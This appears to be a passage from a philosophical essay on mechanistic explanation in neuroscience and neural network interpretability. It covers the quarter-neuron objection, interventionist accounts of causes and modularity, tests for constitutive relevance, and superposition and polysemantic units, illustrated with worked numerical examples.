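The researchers generated images that strongly activate each unit in the first five layers and used them to sort the units into families, such as units for lines and units for curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors and found that units for simple edges feed units for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, the numbers the network learns in training.

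The supposed curve detectors might have been responding to a limited set of curved objects instead. To rule this out, the researchers tested the detectors on artificial curves, and the detectors responded regardless of colour or fill. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and its responses closely matched the original's. Kästner and Crook regard this recomposition as a severe test of the account.

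It is a strong test of whether the proposed mechanism can produce the curve responses, but a much weaker test of whether the original units have other roles. A circuit built only to detect curves could match those responses even if some of the original units also contributed to something else. For a polysemantic unit like the one for cats and cars, researchers would have to repeat the exercise for each phenomenon.

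Rabiza applies the scheme of entities and activities to deep networks. The entities include units, connections, circuits and features, and the activities include the operations that transform one layer's numbers into the next layer's. In an image classifier, the mechanism starts when the network receives an image and ends when it assigns a probability to each label. Rabiza acknowledges that it may be unclear why such abstract structures count as entities, and assumes that they ultimately correspond to parts of the hardware. We can avoid that assumption by identifying a unit by its place in the calculation, as before.

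Both papers deny that the useful parts have to be single units. Kästner and Crook also allow circuits and patterns spread over many units, and Rabiza thinks that studying a unit in isolation often doesn't reveal what it contributes to the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar shift in practice, from neurons to features, which it treats as geometric structures in the space of a component's activations.

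The same paper defines a polysemantic neuron in a way that resembles the crab experiment. Given two concepts and a set of inputs for each, the neuron must activate highly on both sets, and intervening on those activations must affect the behaviour associated with each concept. Weimann and Marder likewise disturbed a neuron during each rhythm and looked for an effect on that rhythm. Observation alone would be inadequate for either a crab or a network, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) makes this point about attention heads as well as neurons.

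The comparison with HSN is less close, because HSN can send different chemicals along different routes, whereas a unit sends the same number to every unit it feeds. A researcher can still block one of the unit's effects by setting the receiving unit's weight on that input to zero, which is roughly like removing one of HSN's signals.

### The quarter-neuron objection

Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists haven't explained what makes one division into parts better than another. Her example is a neuron that releases chemicals at one end when it receives chemicals at the other. In the textbook explanation, receptors open when the chemicals bind to them, and sodium enters the cell. An electrical change then travels along the membrane, calcium enters at the far end, and small sacs release their contents.

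She then describes the same neuron as four chunks of about equal length. The incoming chemicals change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases its chemicals. This quarter-neuron model describes organised parts and real causal relations between them, but it seems to explain almost nothing.

The obvious criteria don't exclude a quarter-neuron. Scientists can measure its properties with several instruments and manipulate it to affect other things, and it exists in healthy animals. It also passes Craver's mutual manipulability test, which requires, roughly, that changing the part can change the whole and vice versa.

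Franklin-Hall takes the stability of a part's properties more seriously. A quarter-neuron changes in many ways when conditions change, but the properties that matter for passing on the signal are as stable as the neuron's overall behaviour. Requiring maximum stability would exclude quarter-neurons only by favouring the basic particles of physics, which most mechanists don't want. Finally, accepting whatever parts scientists use would leave unexplained why they use them. She concludes that the mechanistic account is incomplete rather than false.

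Simon's criterion of near-decomposability gives mechanists a partial reason to prefer textbook parts, such as receptors, to arbitrary ones, such as quarter-neurons. Strong chemical bonds hold a receptor together, and its interactions with its surroundings are weaker. The boundary between two quarter-neurons runs through continuous membrane, and the electrical signal crosses it as easily as it crosses any other point.

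Grouping parts by the strength of their interactions is harder in a neural network, because the size of a weight is a poor measure of that strength. The earlier unit with weights 2 and −4 receives 3 and 1 and has an activation of 2. If we double its weights, its activation becomes 4. If we also halve the weights that later units apply to it, the network's output stays the same, although the unit's incoming connections now look twice as strong. We would have to measure strength by effects instead, and even then a shared unit could fit equally well into two groups, as R did. Kästner and Crook accept that decomposability comes in degrees and regard the degree for any given network as an empirical question.

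A second reply is to consider more phenomena. Suppose one toxin blocks sodium channels along the whole neuron and another blocks calcium channels only at the far end. The textbook model predicts that adding calcium directly to the far end could restore the release of chemicals in both cases. The quarter-neuron model has no variables for sodium or calcium, so it can't represent the experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a model by how much explanatory information it contains, rather than by whether it is explanatory at all, and by that standard the textbook model is clearly better.

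The same reasoning can sometimes favour a piece of a neuron, as it does with HSN. Separating HSN's branches may add little if we only want to explain why activating it leads to egg-laying, but it is useful if we also want to explain why the worm speeds up, because the branches have different effects.

I think this reply succeeds against the quarter-neuron model, but it has a cost.

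## What do interventionist accounts require before two roles count as two?

The drawback is that the number of roles a part has depends on which phenomena we choose to explain. Interventionists, who take causal claims to describe what would change under interventions, offer a test that depends less on this choice. Two roles are distinct if we could change one without changing the other.

Showing that a component matters to two phenomena doesn't show that its contributions to them are separable. Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, describes a toaster whose heating element browns the bread and also expands a metal strip that eventually releases the rack. Removing the element would stop both, which shows that it matters to both. Shielding the strip from the heat would show that the two contributions are separable, because the element would still brown the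 bread.

### Woodward's account of causes

According to Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, *X* causes *Y* in certain background conditions if and only if some possible intervention on *X* in those conditions would change *Y* or the probabilities of its values. The intervention must override the usual causes of *X*, affect *Y* only through *X*, if at all, and be independent of any other causes of *Y*.

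For example, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings a storm. Forcing the needle down by hand is an intervention on the barometer with respect to the storm, and since no storm follows, the barometer's reading doesn't cause storms. The drop in pressure is not such an intervention, because it causes the storm by a route that doesn't go through the barometer.

The definition can miss a cause with two opposing effects. Cartwright points out that something may raise a quantity by one route and lower it by another, so that the two effects cancel. She also discusses a similar, well-known puzzle in which someone pushes a boulder towards a walker, who ducks. The push endangers the walker but also causes the ducking, so the walker survives whether or not anyone pushes the boulder. To find both effects, we have to include the ducking as a variable and hold it fixed. If the walker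 stays upright, the push is fatal. A network component could likewise seem to do nothing because its two contributions to an output cancel.

### From causes to mechanisms

For Woodward, a mechanistic explanation starts with a causal relation between an input and an output and fills in the variables between them, which describe the parts of the system. His example is a Rube Goldberg machine, a deliberately overcomplicated device, in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. The steps in between include a golf ball releasing a toy bus and the bus knocking a ball onto a mousetrap.

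He thinks these details deepen the explanation partly because each link usually holds in more circumstances than the whole chain does. If each of ten links held under 95% of the disturbances we might try, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold under only about 60% of them.

Peter Menzies gave a more formal version of this account in 2012. As Cartwright presents it, the causal structure of a mechanism is a set of equations that together yield the relation between input and output. Any variable on a path from the input to the output belongs to the mechanism.

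Cartwright objects that these equations describe a mechanism's regular behaviour but not the arrangement of parts that produces it. She imagines sharpening pencils with a machine that starts when she flies a kite, and the kite pulls open a door. We can write an equation in which flying the kite opens the door, without describing how the two are attached. She concedes that we could include such facts in the descriptions of the variables, but thinks they would then be easy to overlook. This matters for counting roles because one component may support several equations even if none of its properties is a variable in them.

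### Modularity

Menzies also requires the equations to be modular. Woodward defines a set of causal generalisations as modular to the extent that each remains stable under interventions that change the others.

Modularity requires only that later links work when they receive their usual inputs, so cutting the string that releases the toy bus doesn't violate it, even though the page no longer turns. If someone then pushes the bus down the ramp by hand, it still hits the ball, and the rest of the machine works as before.

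It doesn't require causes to act independently of each other either. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so the two causes interact. But soaking the match disrupts only the relation between these causes and the match lighting. If we could light the match some other way, it would still start a fire, and the fire would still boil water.

Woodward illustrates a real failure of modularity with a hypothetical gene network in which disabling one gene changes the connections among the others. Comparing the network before and after would be a poor way to learn what the gene normally does, because the rest of the network no longer works as it did. Biologists who infer a gene's function from such experiments therefore assume some modularity.

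In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe disabling units as the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network. Researchers who do this assume that disabling one unit doesn't change how the other parts of the network work. The assumption is safer here than in biology, at least for the network's own equations, because disabling a unit in a trained network leaves all the other weights unchanged.

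Modularity comes in degrees, and Woodward treats it as a feature of a description rather than of the system. A description of the brain in terms of judgement and emotion might be much less modular than one in terms of individual neurons. He notes that spatial separation is a good clue to modularity in machines, since it is easier to interfere with one part if the others are somewhere else. This clue may be missing when a single component plays two roles.

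To see what modularity requires of a part with two roles, suppose a unit has activation *h* and two later variables depend on it, with *y* = 2 × *h* and *z* = 3 × *h*.

| Intervention | *h* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| set *h* to 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| cut the link from *h* to *y* | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two relations are modular because we can cut the first and leave the second intact. But any intervention on *h* changes both *y* and *z*. A researcher can therefore show that a unit has two separable effects without being able to change just one of them by overwriting the unit's activation.

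### Cartwright's carburettor

Cartwright considers the modularity requirement "far too strong". Her best-known counterexample is a carburettor, the device that mixes petrol with air in older car engines. The shape of its chamber partly determines how much petrol enters by each route, and several other causal relations in the carburettor depend on the same shape. This is good engineering because using one piece of metal for several jobs saves space and material.

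Nobody can change one of these relations alone, because that would require a new chamber, which would change the others too. The relations are still distinct, because they have different causes and effects. The argument's conclusion is that distinct causal relations need not be modular.

In a simplified carburettor with invented numbers, the petrol in the chamber is *a* × *P*, where *P* is the amount pumped, and the drop in air pressure is *b* × *A*, where *A* is the airflow. The coefficient *a* equals the chamber's width, and *b* equals 6 divided by the width.

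| Width | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

An engineer who wants to raise *a* from 2 to 3 has to widen the chamber, which lowers *b* from 3 to 2.

Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended modularity against Cartwright, and their definition of it suggests a reply. It requires only that one can set the effect in one equation, overriding its usual causes, without changing the other equations. Someone could inject petrol into the chamber until it holds 5 units, however much the pump supplies. The chamber keeps its shape, so the drop in pressure is still 3 × *A*.

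A second reply relies on Woodward's point that modularity is a property of a description. If we add the width as a variable, the petrol is width × *P* and the drop in pressure is 6 × *A* / width. Widening the chamber now changes the values of both effects but leaves both equations the same, so the width is an ordinary common cause.

The carburettor shows that two causal relations can be distinct even if we can't adjust their strengths separately, and adding a variable for the width doesn't change this. The first reply shows that modularity doesn't require separate adjustment, because overriding one effect is enough. But this assumes that we can override one effect without disturbing the other. If injecting petrol always disturbed the airflow, we could not tell from the experiment whether the second relation had stayed the same.

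Cartwright objects more generally that, on Woodward's account, a factor can't be a cause if it is impossible to change that factor alone, even if other evidence, such as tracing the process step by step, suggests that it is one.

A researcher can adjust each of a neural network unit's outgoing weights separately. The unit's incoming weights are more like the carburettor's chamber, because changing one alters what the unit sends along all its outgoing connections. In a model that leaves out the unit and relates the network's inputs directly to its outputs, that change would alter several relations at once.

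### Mutual manipulability

We need to know that a part contributes to a behaviour before asking whether its contributions are separable. Craver's mutual manipulability test, from his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, is meant to establish this. Under this test, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour of the whole if changing either would change the other.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the relevant experiments with *C. elegans*, a worm that backs away when its head is touched. The touch-sensitive neuron ALML is part of the mechanism. In bottom-up experiments, researchers silence the neuron to see whether a tap still makes the worm retreat, or stimulate it to see whether the worm retreats without a tap. In a top-down experiment, they tap the head and record the neuron's response.

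Requiring both directions excludes side effects. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which increases when people perform mental tasks. Preventing the increase wouldn't stop someone from performing the task, so Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

A part that passes the test for two phenomena matters to both, but its contributions may still be inseparable. For example, the carburettor's chamber affects both the petrol supply and the air pressure, which is why it is hard to adjust one without the other.

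### Why interventions on a whole are fat-handed

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini argue that the top-down half of Craver's test can't be satisfied if "changing" means intervening in Woodward's sense. An intervention on the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole. But the whole can't change unless at least one of its parts does. Anything that changes the whole therefore also changes a part by a route that bypasses the whole, which makes the intervention fat-handed.

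Suppose a relay team has four runners who take 15 seconds each, for a total of 60 seconds. The total can't fall to 58 unless someone runs faster. A coach can try to speed up a runner by shouting, but can't do it by lowering the total first.

Craver and colleagues consider how an intervention could change both a part and the whole that contains it. The intervention could change the whole, which then changes the part, or change the part, which then changes the whole. Either would require causation between part and whole, which both Craver and colleagues and their critics reject. In the critics' argument, the remaining possibility is that the intervention changes both directly, which would violate Woodward's conditions.

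Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, notes that Baumgartner and Gebharter don't rule out interventions on a part with respect to the whole. He also describes Woodward's later, looser conditions, which allow an intervention on a variable to also change whatever it depends on non-causally. By this standard, we can intervene on the relay team's total time by making a runner faster.

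In a comment on Piccinini's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the philosopher Beate Krickel argues that the relaxed standard is difficult to use for discovering parts, because we would have to know that something is a part before we could tell whether the intervention meets the standard.

### Piccinini's reply and matched experiments

Piccinini thinks something must be wrong with the objection, because scientists carry out top-down and bottom-up experiments all the time. But the dispute is over what kind of intervention these experiments involve, not whether they take place, so this alone isn't a good reply.

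He argues more convincingly that manipulating a whole involves ordinary causation among its parts. Researchers change the input to the whole, which affects the parts, including the one they are studying. He also denies that one intervention reaches the part and the whole by two separate paths. For example, when he pushes a shopping cart full of groceries, a single push moves both the groceries and the loaded cart.

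Krickel replies that interventionists define causal paths by the variables on them, so paths with different variables are different paths. In any case, the objection depends only on the push changing both variables and neither variable causing the other. This seems right, so the objection still applies to the original test however the paths are counted.

Craver and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing interventions on the whole with interventions on its input. They treat the worm's retreat as a process that begins with a tap on the head and ends with backward movement. A part belongs to the mechanism if its activity is causally between the two. Four conditions are jointly enough to establish this:

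- If researchers tap the head while they block the neuron, this prevents or alters the retreat.
- If they stimulate the neuron, the worm retreats.
- If they tap the head and the worm retreats, the neuron is active too.
- The activity that they block or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity that the tap produces, and in an overlapping range.

They call this the matched interlevel experiments account, after the last condition. The condition is particularly useful when one variable has several effects. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head can't. Without the matching condition, we might combine the first two results and wrongly conclude that the neuron's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills it. Similarly, a researcher who sets a network unit's activation far above any value that real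 inputs produce may learn little about the unit's usual roles.

A part can fail these tests and still belong to the mechanism. Removing one kidney usually has no visible effect, because the other keeps the concentration of the blood normal. A bicycle won't work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but stimulating the bracket won't propel the bicycle.

### The criticism in *Ergo*

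Baumgartner and Casini object in the philosophy journal *Ergo* that failing these four conditions doesn't show that something is not part of a mechanism. They see this as a retreat from Craver's original aim of separating parts that matter from parts that don't. The objection is fair, but it matters less if we only want evidence that a component contributes to a phenomenon.

They also think that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that there is a causal path from the input to the part and from the part to the output. Two of the three experiments would then be enough, and the matching condition would serve no purpose. Or it might mean that the input can actually influence the output through the part, in which case all four conditions together are not enough.

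To show this, Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with a part and a bypass, where the bypass is on whenever the input is on. Everything else depends on which of three background conditions holds:

| Background | When is the part on? | When is the output on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when the part and the bypass are both on |
| 2 | only when an experimenter turns it on | when the part is on |
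| 3 | when the input is on | when the bypass is on |

Suppose each experiment takes place in a different background. In the first, blocking the part stops the output. In the second, turning on the part turns on the output. In the third, turning on the input turns on both the part and the output. The part's values match across the experiments, so it meets all four conditions. But the input affects the part only in the third background, where the part has no effect on the output. The input therefore never affects the output through the part.

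Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background fixed, blocking the bypass and checking whether the input still makes a difference to the output. Running all three original experiments in the same background would also exclude this example. The problem could realistically arise with components whose effects depend on context. A researcher who combines results from different inputs to a network might assign a unit a role that it doesn't play on any of those inputs.

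Pedalling a bicycle doesn't affect its bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and moving. If we include the bracket in the mechanism anyway because it influences how the bicycle responds, it is hard to exclude gravity and road friction.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own No De-Coupling theory, which uses fat-handedness to identify a mechanism's parts. They look for a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, however many causes are added to the model. The four runners' times are such a set, because nothing can change the total without changing at least one of them. The theory counts both kidneys as parts but not the bicycle bracket. Researchers cannot check every possible cause, so the evidence that a set qualifies is repeated failure to change the phenomenon without changing the set.

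### Kistler's multi-level models

Kistler argues that the account of Craver and colleagues leaves no room for levels. If a mechanism is just a chain between an input and an output, we can replace a neuron's firing with the chain of molecular events that makes it up. We can then break down those events too, until only one chain of the most basic events remains. Neurons and worms would be just convenient labels for parts of this chain. But scientists manipulate and measure neurons and whole worms as well as molecules, and Kistler takes this as a strong reason to regard them all as real.

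He proposes building models in two stages. In the first, researchers use methods suited to the level of whatever they are changing or measuring. For example, they touch the worm's head with an instrument about the size of the head, record from a neuron with an electrode a few milliseconds later, and then watch through a magnifying glass as the whole worm retreats. Together with experiments that stimulate and block the neuron, these observations give a purely causal model of what the neuron depends on and what depends on it.

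In the second stage, researchers combine the models for different parts and add part-whole relations. They can do this if the neuron is inside the worm, its activity occurs between the touch and the retreat, and the experiments show that this activity is a causal intermediary. No single experiment detects the part-whole relation directly.

Kistler calls his proposal a "raw sketch", and the idea of level-specific methods would need more work for neural networks. Researchers can use the same technique, overwriting activations, on a unit, an attention head or a whole layer, so the level would have to depend on which activations they overwrite rather than on the kind of instrument.

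### Testing for separate contributions

All these accounts of parts and wholes provide tests of whether something belongs to a mechanism. Applying the matched experiments to two phenomena would take six in total, three for each, and a part could pass them all even if its two contributions were inseparable. Testing separability requires at least two more experiments. In one, we change the part's contribution to the first phenomenon and measure the second phenomenon. In the other, we change its contribution to the second and measure the first.

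Experiments on the worm neuron HSN came close to changing one role without changing the other, because researchers could disrupt the neuron's effects on egg-laying and on the worm's speed separately. In a neural network, the equivalent is to change one of a unit's roles and check that its other roles stay fixed.

Researchers should test whether each effect can be disrupted without the other. Suppose HSN directly affected only speed, and moving faster made the worm lay eggs. Researchers could still disrupt egg-laying without affecting speed, and that result alone would wrongly suggest that HSN contributes to each separately. The reverse experiment would reveal the mistake, because preventing the worm from speeding up would also stop it from laying eggs.

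## How does a unit come to carry several features?

The reason a unit has several roles partly determines whether a researcher can change one without changing the others. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. But a unit can also be polysemantic in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature, either because the features' directions don't align with individual units or because of chance in training.

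### Rotated features

Suppose a layer has two units and encodes two features with strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂. The layer could give each feature its own unit, but it could also compute:

unit 1 = 0.8 × *f*₁ − 0.6 × *f*₂

unit 2 = 0.6 × *f*₁ + 0.8 × *f*₂

Each feature now affects both units, but the next layer can still recover *f*₁ as 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2, and *f*₂ as 0.8 × unit 2 − 0.6 × unit 1. The features' directions are still perpendicular, but they are rotated about 37 degrees from the units' axes. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that such a rotation changes how the units respond but not the angles between the features. Polysemantic units therefore don't show that a layer is short of dimensions.

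There is more reason to expect features to line up with units in some parts of a network than in others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts two parts of a transformer. The calculation depends on the units' axes where each unit applies its own ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The residual stream is a running total to which attention heads and layers of units add their outputs. No operation there singles out the axes, so features may lie in any direction.

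Even where the axes matter, a network may encode features as combinations of units, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes. Sometimes combining features is useful. For example, a network can multiply *x* by *y* using the identity *x* × *y* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4. A few ReLU units can approximate each square, and some of those units will respond to both *x* and *y*. One could also treat the sum and the difference as the features, in which case these units are not polysemantic.

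### Three features in two units

With three features and two units, no rotation can give every feature its own unit. The best arrangement spaces the features' directions 120 degrees apart. Let feature 1 have the direction (1, 0), feature 2 the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 the direction (−0.5, −0.87). The two units have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative.

To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the feature's coordinate for that unit and adds the results. It then applies a ReLU:

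| Features present | Units 1 and 2 | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, it produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two features. The ReLU removes this interference because it is negative, so each feature is read out perfectly when it appears by itself.

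When features 1 and 2 appear together, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. A more elaborate readout could correct this by using the fact that features are always either fully present or absent, because no other combination then gives the activations 0.5 and 0.87. No readout can correct the last row, because when all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input.

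### Why sharing pays when features are rare

The 120-degree arrangement makes errors only when features occur together, so it works best when they are rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The layer could instead give features 1 and 2 a unit each and always output 0 for feature 3. Its average squared error would then be *p*, because it would be wrong by 1 whenever feature 3 was present. The average squared error of the 120-degree arrangement is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

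| Probability of each feature | Error with feature 3 left out | Error with all three sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Sharing a unit is slightly worse when each feature is present half the time, but it reduces the error by a factor of more than 60 when each is present 1% of the time. Most features of text are probably rare. For example, few sentences mention a cathedral, and fewer mention both a cathedral and a carburettor.

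*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made this explanation well known. The paper trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using a readout like the one above. It varied how rare the features were and how heavily errors on each one counted. Some features got their own dimension, some shared dimensions, and the network dropped the rest. The shared arrangements included pairs of opposite directions, the 120-degree triangle, and pentagons.

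The same article notes that real networks, like the toy ones, have clean and polysemantic units in the same layer. It also predicts, from the toy results, many polysemantic units where features are very rare, which would fit the early layers of language models. The match is encouraging but not decisive, because rotation would also produce polysemantic units. The article describes superposition as likely to carry over to real networks, but describes the geometry as much less certain to.

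*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the same trade-off in a simpler model. According to Shi and colleagues, partial sharing helps in that model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is either present or absent exceeds this threshold if it is present less than about 21% of the time.

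### What researchers have learned since 2022

Later work suggests that the geometry is less universal than it first seemed. Shi and colleagues report that different training objectives produce different shapes, and that features that tend to occur together can form clusters or rings. In some of these models, correlated features help reconstruct each other, so overlap is not always harmful.

Storing features is also much easier than computing with them. If only a few features are present at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. In 2024, Adler and Shavit studied networks of fixed depth that must be able to perform any task from a certain family, such as reporting which of many chosen pairs of features are both present. They showed that the number of outputs such a network can handle grows no faster than roughly the square of its width. This limit applies to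 the whole family of tasks, so a network built for just one of them may do better.

It is also less clear that training will find a way to compute in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 units to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. It made smaller errors than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

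Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the same task without the mixing in 2026. When they trained their network on squared errors, it still served half of the features and dropped the rest. When they trained it on errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, the features shared units. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers copied one feature's activity pattern onto another feature's units, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

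This is good evidence that a unit can play several roles at once, at least in a small network. It also shows that whether units do so depends on what training penalises, as well as on how many features the network has to represent in limited space.

### Accidents of training

A network starts training with random weights, so each feature affects some units more than others. Training may then strengthen the connections that were already strongest. If two features start out with the same strongest unit, that unit may end up carrying both, even though other units carry none.

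Such coincidences are likely even when units outnumber features. If 10 features are each assigned at random to one of 20 units, the probability that at least two share a unit is about 93.5%. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this kind of accidental sharing in 2024 in simplified networks with enough units for every feature. Shi and colleagues add that noise, or a penalty that favours having few active units, can preserve the sharing once it has formed.

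In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested how much the course of training matters. Their networks received 512 features compressed into 64 numbers and had to recover all 512. An input contained 8 features on average. A layer of 1,024 units, twice the number of features, connected the input to the output.

Jermyn and colleagues scored each unit by dividing its largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A unit that responds to only one feature scores 1. The cat-and-car units A and B would score 2 / 4 = 0.5 and 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67. They called a unit monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

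Networks trained at different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the weights, reached the same accuracy with very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, and another 5 had two. At low rates, many units were polysemantic. Starting each unit with a negative bias, a constant that keeps the unit inactive unless its input is strong, also pushed training towards monosemantic units.

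A lack of units therefore didn't force these networks to have polysemantic ones. Though polysemantic by accident, the units may still have been useful. Most of them responded to the majority of features, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what algorithm the most polysemantic networks were using. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic units, which helped to adjust how confident the output was.

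Another possible cause is noise that researchers add deliberately. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the hypothesis that dropout spreads each feature over several units, so that each unit is likely to help encode several features.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. The cause matters because the right change of axes will completely separate features that a layer has merely rotated, while features in superposition may still interfere with each other whatever axes a researcher chooses.

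### Response, information and use

Someone who says that a unit carries two features may mean that it responds to both, that its activation gives information about both, or that the network uses both. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often look for patterns in the inputs that activate it most. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often for random directions in a layer as for trained neurons. A convincing set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a particular role.

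A unit's information about a feature is the amount by which knowing its activation reduces our uncertainty about that feature. If the four kinds of photograph in the cat-and-car example are equally common, learning whether a photograph contains a cat gives one bit of information, because yes and no are equally likely. Unit A gives half a bit about cats, because we can tell whether there is a cat when the activation is 0 or 4, but not when it is 2. It gives half a bit about cars for the same reason. Unit B also responds to both features, but it gives a full bit about each because its activation is different for all four kinds of photograph.

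Researchers usually measure the information in activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. A probe can miss information that is there. Shi and colleagues describe a unit whose activation is +1 when only one feature is present, −1 when only the other is present, and 0 when both or neither are present. A linear probe, which can only scale the activation and add a constant, explains at most half of the variation in either feature. If each feature is present 1% of the time, a readout with a ReLU explains about 99% of the variation.

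A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues showed that some networks with random weights contain readable information about whether both features in any given pair are present. Because these networks haven't been trained, they can't have learned to represent this information for use in a later step.

### Harding's conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input, with a test for each:

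| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property. | A probe predicts the property on inputs outside its training data. |
| Use | The network uses this information to perform its task. | Reducing the information makes the output worse in the expected way. |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property. | On an input where the network fails, correcting the information improves the output. |

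She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

The phrase "in the expected way" excludes irrelevant damage. Suppose a language model is given "The man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" as the next word. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

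Misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher could change the activations so that they encode a noun. If the suspicion is right, the model should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

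*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a network that must judge whether things are the same. If an internal state encodes "same" for two different inputs, this helps explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

Harding also requires that an intervention leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, which she calls the control condition. For example, the same activations might encode both a noun's number and the sentence's grammatical structure. If removing the information about number also scrambles the information about structure, worse performance doesn't show which of them the network was using.

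A single polysemantic unit makes the control condition hard to satisfy. Suppose units A and B have activations of 4 and 3 on a photograph of a cat and a car, and a researcher wants to remove the *car* feature. Lowering A to 2 changes the next layer's value for *car* from 1 to −1, but also raises *cat* from 1 to 2. Setting both units to 2 changes *car* to 0 and leaves *cat* at 1. So it makes sense to test the whole layer's activations for each feature, even if the question is about one unit.

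In a real network, researchers can't train probes for every property that an intervention might disturb. Harding suggests choosing properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour, training several probes for each, and preferring small changes to the activations. The resulting evidence that the network uses information about a property can be stronger or weaker.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a neuron as polysemantic only if intervening on it affects the behaviour tied to both concepts. This definition has no equivalent of the control condition, so unit A would qualify even though overwriting it always disturbs the cat and car behaviours together.

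A common measure of such effects is the indirect effect, which is how much intervening on a component changes some measure of the output. If removing a unit's information lowers the probability of "is" from 99% to 50%, its indirect effect is 49 percentage points. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* notes that the result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation, such as zero, an average or the activation from another input. Selectivity is the extent to which a component explains the behaviour in question and as little else as possible. It is in doubt for a unit with several roles, but the paper notes that researchers rarely measure it.

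*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that Harding's conditions make claims about representation less general by tying it to a task, and that the condition on misrepresentation is unnecessary. The first objection is weaker when we want to identify causal roles, because a role already depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. The second seems right for this purpose, because a unit can contribute to an output whether or not we can describe some of its activations as mistakes.

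### How common are polysemantic neurons in language models?

Studies of language models have repeatedly found neurons that respond to several things, but the numbers depend heavily on the method. In 2020, Geva and colleagues examined the text that most strongly activated individual neurons in a small language model and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns may be related, so this is not a count of unrelated features.

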